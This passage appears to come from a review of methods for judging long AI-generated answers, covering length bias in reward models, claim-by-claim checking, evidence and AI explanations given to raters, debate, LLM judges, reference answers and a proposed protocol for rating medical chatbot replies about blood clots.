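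Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss such side effects, because a language model trained with that reward model may write quite different answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score based only on the fixed set can reliably distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. They also tested an existing length correction. It seemed to work when they pooled answers to many prompts, as the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four recent reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases had measured whether the trained model became more confident.

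## Which ways of rating bring judgments closer to substance?

Corrections for length adjust votes that people have already cast, so they can't add a judgment of accuracy if raters didn't make one. Other remedies change the rater's task by having raters score accuracy separately, check one claim at a time, consult evidence or an expert's answer, or leave part of the work to a language model.

### Separate scores for accuracy

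Wu and Aji ran their comparison of flawed answers again and asked for three verdicts on each pair instead of one. Accuracy covered factual correctness and logical consistency, helpfulness covered relevance and depth, and language covered clarity, grammar and tone. GPT-4 gave each verdict in a separate query. These are its Elo scores for answers of about 100 words, and for correct answers half as long:

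| Type of answer | One overall verdict | Accuracy only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, 50 words | 1096 | 1158 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1206 | 993 |
| About three major factual errors | 861 | 794 |

When GPT-4 judges answers overall, it rates a long answer with minor errors above a short correct one 65% of the time, but when it judges accuracy alone, the short correct answer wins 72% of the time. Halving a correct answer's length lowered its overall rating by 386 points but its accuracy rating by only 42. The penalty for major errors shrank much less, from 621 points overall to 406 on accuracy. Judging accuracy alone stopped GPT-4 from weighing the errors it detected against length.

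The same change did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgments. On accuracy, they gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955, so the correct answer would win 51% of the time. The graduates' accuracy scores were close to their overall scores, which Wu and Aji take as a sign that the graduates had put accuracy first from the start. Separate scores therefore mainly help judges who notice errors but let length outweigh them.

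Even GPT-4 did not rate the three qualities fully independently. For language, it gave correct answers 1415 points and answers with major factual errors 995, though the two groups were supposed to differ only in their facts. Some of that penalty may be fair, because a factual error can also make an answer less coherent, as in advice about combining flute-playing with yoga. Anyone who combines the scores also has to decide how much each should count, and the experts in Hwang and colleagues' study seemed to weigh the qualities differently.

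### One claim at a time

Suppose a patient with a blood clot in the leg asks what the tablets do and how long recovery takes, and a chatbot replies:

> Your body breaks down the clot over weeks or months. The blood thinner dissolves it. People usually take the tablets for at least three months, and you can usually keep walking.

To check this answer claim by claim, a rater first splits it into four statements that can each be true or false: the body breaks down the clot over weeks or months, blood thinners dissolve the clot, treatment usually lasts at least three months, and walking is usually safe. In the second, the rater has to replace "it" with "the clot" so that the statement makes sense by itself. The rater then looks for evidence on each one. The second is false, and is the mistake that one of Xu and colleagues' experts caught. The other three are true, so the answer scores 75%.

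Krishna and colleagues compared this method with overall scores on 120 long summaries. Three raters judged each summary both ways, though not always the same three. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 for summaries of stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical articles.

Averaging alone could explain the smaller spread, so the spread doesn't prove that the raters were more accurate. An average of many small judgments varies less than one large judgment because random mistakes cancel out. If each rater had a 10% chance of getting each of 20 clauses wrong, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so in this case the finer judgments only made the result more precise.

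Checking every clause is slow, but Krishna and colleagues found that judging a random half of the clauses gave nearly the same ranking of summaries as judging them all (Kendall's τ of 0.89, meaning about 94% of pairs came out in the same order). Sampling clauses this way is a good way to save time when comparing systems, but a poor way to check whether a particular medical answer is safe, because raters may skip a dangerous clause.

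Cutting an answer into claims also loses information. The reply about the clot doesn't mention that sudden breathlessness can mean the clot has reached the lungs and needs emergency treatment. This omission doesn't make any claim false, so it doesn't lower the score. The score doesn't reflect emphasis either. An answer could spend five true sentences on the bleeding that blood thinners sometimes cause and one on the deaths they prevent, and score 100% while frightening the patient out of taking them. Every claim also counts equally, which Krishna and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. A mistake about walking would lower the clot reply's score as much as a mistake about when to stop the tablets.

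Marking errors in place avoids some of these problems. The rater highlights "dissolves it" in the full text and labels it false, so the surrounding sentences stay in view. A separate label can record what is missing, as in Sachdeva and colleagues' HaluQuestQA. But if a sentence is unmarked, we can't tell whether the rater checked it and found it correct or skipped it. Claim-by-claim checking requires the rater to judge every claim.

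### Evidence, explanations and arguments

Neither method gives raters the facts they need to check a claim, such as whether blood thinners dissolve clots. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested several ways to help people check claims. Each of 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection that people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. Three others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that ChatGPT wrote from those passages, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

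The passages and the explanations helped about equally, raising accuracy from 59% to 73% and 74%. Explanations were much faster, at one minute per claim compared with two and a half for passages. But the averages hide what happened when ChatGPT was wrong:

| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
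| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Adding the passages didn't significantly help, although people spent 2.7 minutes per claim and said they relied mostly on the passages. Showing arguments for both sides removed the harm from wrong explanations but also much of the benefit from correct ones. Each group had only 16 people and made about 70 judgments on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so the figures in the right-hand column are rough.

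ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people who read its explanations were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT alone. Based on the figures in the table, explanations lead to higher average accuracy than passages when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. A better model would therefore make explanations look more useful even if people caught no more of its mistakes. They might well catch fewer, because people most often recognized a wrong explanation when it contradicted itself, and stronger models presumably do that less often.

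In a larger study at Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built an AI checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowdworkers' majority verdict. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. That figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences.

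Jain and colleagues then showed crowdworkers different parts of the checker's output for the difficult sentences. Only the search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. Crowdworkers who saw them were right 79.3% of the time when the checker's verdict, which they did not see, was correct, up from 71.3% without help, and they did no worse when the verdict was wrong. Those who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts were right 84% to 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Si and colleagues found the same pattern with a weaker model and less realistic material.

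With help from the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Some of the gain may come from practice, since many of these raters could have done the task before. In a later round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped them. Seeing the checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate, so help that is useful to beginners may hinder experienced raters.

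Explanations don't always mislead people. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents for each that they could click to open on the same page. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Researchers usually see far less checking when sources are behind external links. Participants accepted wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, and 32% or 39% with one, depending on its type. These differences were not significant.

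The design let people be cautious easily, since instead of accepting a verdict they could say that more research was needed. The explanations also quoted the documents, so people could check them against the source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that this reduces the risk of being misled because readers can see when a quotation is out of context, but warns that more powerful models may write more persuasive misleading explanations.

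In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested arguments for both sides, having two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Readers' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which could be wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

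The 16-point gain from debate is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers had made sure that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, and the group started below chance. If the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final score of 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining several readers' votes after a debate did somewhat better, reaching 62.5% by majority vote and 65.3% when confident votes counted for more. Discussing the debate with other readers added nothing.

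### Language models as judges

An AI checker that looks up one sentence at a time has a narrower job than a judge of a whole report. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested models as judges of whole texts. Their benchmark has 1,944 judging tasks with expert verdicts, covering research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. The texts average more than 9,000 tokens, compared with a few hundred in most earlier tests of LLM judges.

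The best combination of model and instructions matched the experts 67.4% of the time, and the average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%. There is no figure for how often the experts would have matched one another, so some of the shortfall may come from disagreement among the experts, which no judge could avoid. The judges included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and newer models may do better.

A model judge can reward apparent thoroughness. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst in a chemistry program when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens on the program's commands, a rival program and other generalities, but had only a few sentences on orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model and the best judge on average, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The same model gave 8.85 to a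 long answer about the wrong technology, one with a similar name, which people scored at 5.37.

Judges did worse on longer texts in only some of the collections. Some judges were also affected by the order of the two texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of pairs of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its first verdict 79% of the time, and Kimi-K2.6 did so 11% of the time. Running every comparison in both orders exposes this fault but doubles the number of comparisons.

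Giving the judges a reference, such as an expert's answer or relevant evidence, raised their average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.7%. Most of the gain came from tasks with a definite final answer, where accuracy rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. Rubrics raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8% but lowered it on medical reviews. Judges given both a rubric and a reference did no better than judges given only the reference.

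### An expert's answer to compare with

References can help human raters too. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 questions from recent exam papers in Chinese and recent ELI5 threads in English. Experts discarded any reference answer they thought didn't cover what the question needed. Raters then listed the key points in the reference and compared two answers on those points alone, with ties allowed. A language model had already tidied up the human answers, which removed some differences in style.

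Two raters agreed with a kappa of about 0.65, compared with 0.40 to 0.65 among Xu and colleagues' experts, who had no references. Three people with doctorates who repeated the task matched the final labels 79.9% of the time, and GPT-5 matched them 62.5% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched only 47.7%, partly because that rule can never predict a tie. Language models also rarely recognised ties. The best of those tested found 9% of them in English and 15% in Chinese.

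Raters agree more when they share a reference answer, whether or not it is right. One question in the benchmark asks why drinking water doesn't make kidney stone pain worse. The reference answer says that extra urine helps push the stone out. One of the two answers being rated says something similar, and the other, from a person who has had kidney stones, says that drinking does make the pain worse. The first wins because it matches the reference, but the second may have a point, since more urine behind a blockage can raise the pressure that causes the pain. A rater who follows the procedure cannot credit an answer for challenging the question.

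The method is also slow, at about seven minutes per comparison. Raters earned $2 per question for four to six comparisons, or roughly $3 to $4 an hour. Such low pay gives raters a strong reason to hurry, but raising it would make a study more expensive.

A rubric written for the individual question can serve the same purpose as a reference, and it can list points that several good answers might make in different ways. It needs to be specific, because judging with a general rubric was no better than guessing in Lv and colleagues' study.

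### What published studies leave out

Readers can judge these methods only if researchers say which one they used. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers, from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. They checked each for 20 details that another team would need to repeat or interpret the study. They had expected most papers to report 15 or 16, but the median paper reported seven.

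| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
| --- | --- |
| Qualities the raters judged | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | About 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How disagreements were settled | About 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

About 65% of the papers did not say where the researchers had found their raters. Mei and colleagues gave credit for even a brief mention, so adequate reporting is rarer than that. Half of the papers that described the raters called them domain experts, but researchers can use the word "expert" loosely, as Wu and Aji did for their graduate raters.

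The team wrote a model paragraph about its own study to show that a few sentences can cover most of these details. The coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions is given as 73% in that paragraph but 81% in the methods section. Publishing the individual ratings would let readers settle such discrepancies.

### A protocol for medical answers

Suppose researchers want to know which of two chatbots gives better answers to people recovering from a blood clot. They could proceed like this:

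1. **Set the sample size.** If one chatbot gives the better answer in 60% of the pairs that aren't ties, the researchers need about 194 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Allowing for ties in a fifth of the pairs, they collect 250 real questions from patients.
2. **Write the rubric first.** Before seeing any answers, two clinicians list the essential points for each question and the omissions that could be dangerous. Working in this order keeps a fluent answer from shaping their idea of a complete one.
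3. **Prepare the answers.** The researchers remove the chatbots' names and give all the answers the same layout. They leave the length alone but record it.
4. **Plant some errors.** They add 30 correct answers in which they have changed one fact, such as "three months" to "three weeks". The share that the clinicians catch shows how much it means when they find nothing wrong in the other answers.
5. **Check the claims.** Two other clinicians independently mark every claim as true, false or uncertain. They can see quotations from medical guidelines, but no verdict from a language model. They also check each answer against the rubric and note which errors or omissions could cause serious harm.
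6. **Ask patients different questions.** A separate group of patients rates how clear and useful each answer is. Nobody rates both accuracy and clarity, which prevents a halo effect between the two.
7. **Deal with disagreements.** When the two clinicians differ, each sees the other's evidence and may change the verdict. A third decides what remains. The researchers keep the original verdicts, so they can report how often the clinicians disagreed and how often the evidence settled it.
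8. **Combine the results by a rule fixed in advance.** An answer with a potentially harmful error or omission loses to one without. Otherwise, the answer that correctly covers more essential points wins, and equal numbers make a tie. The patients' ratings appear separately.

For example, suppose the rubric for the question about blood thinners has five points: what the tablets do, how long to take them, how the body clears the clot, the risk of bleeding, and the emergency signs of a clot in the lungs. Three of the reply's four claims are true, but it correctly covers only two of the five points. Because it omits the emergency signs, it would lose to a plainer answer that included them and had no dangerous faults.

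If the answers average ten claims each, the two clinicians have to make 10,000 judgments, not counting the planted errors. At the 41 seconds per clause that Krishna and colleagues measured, this would take 114 hours. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters, who had to search the web, judged about 25 sentences an hour, a rate at which the work would take 400 hours. A single rater who spent two minutes picking a favourite from each pair would finish in a little over eight hours.
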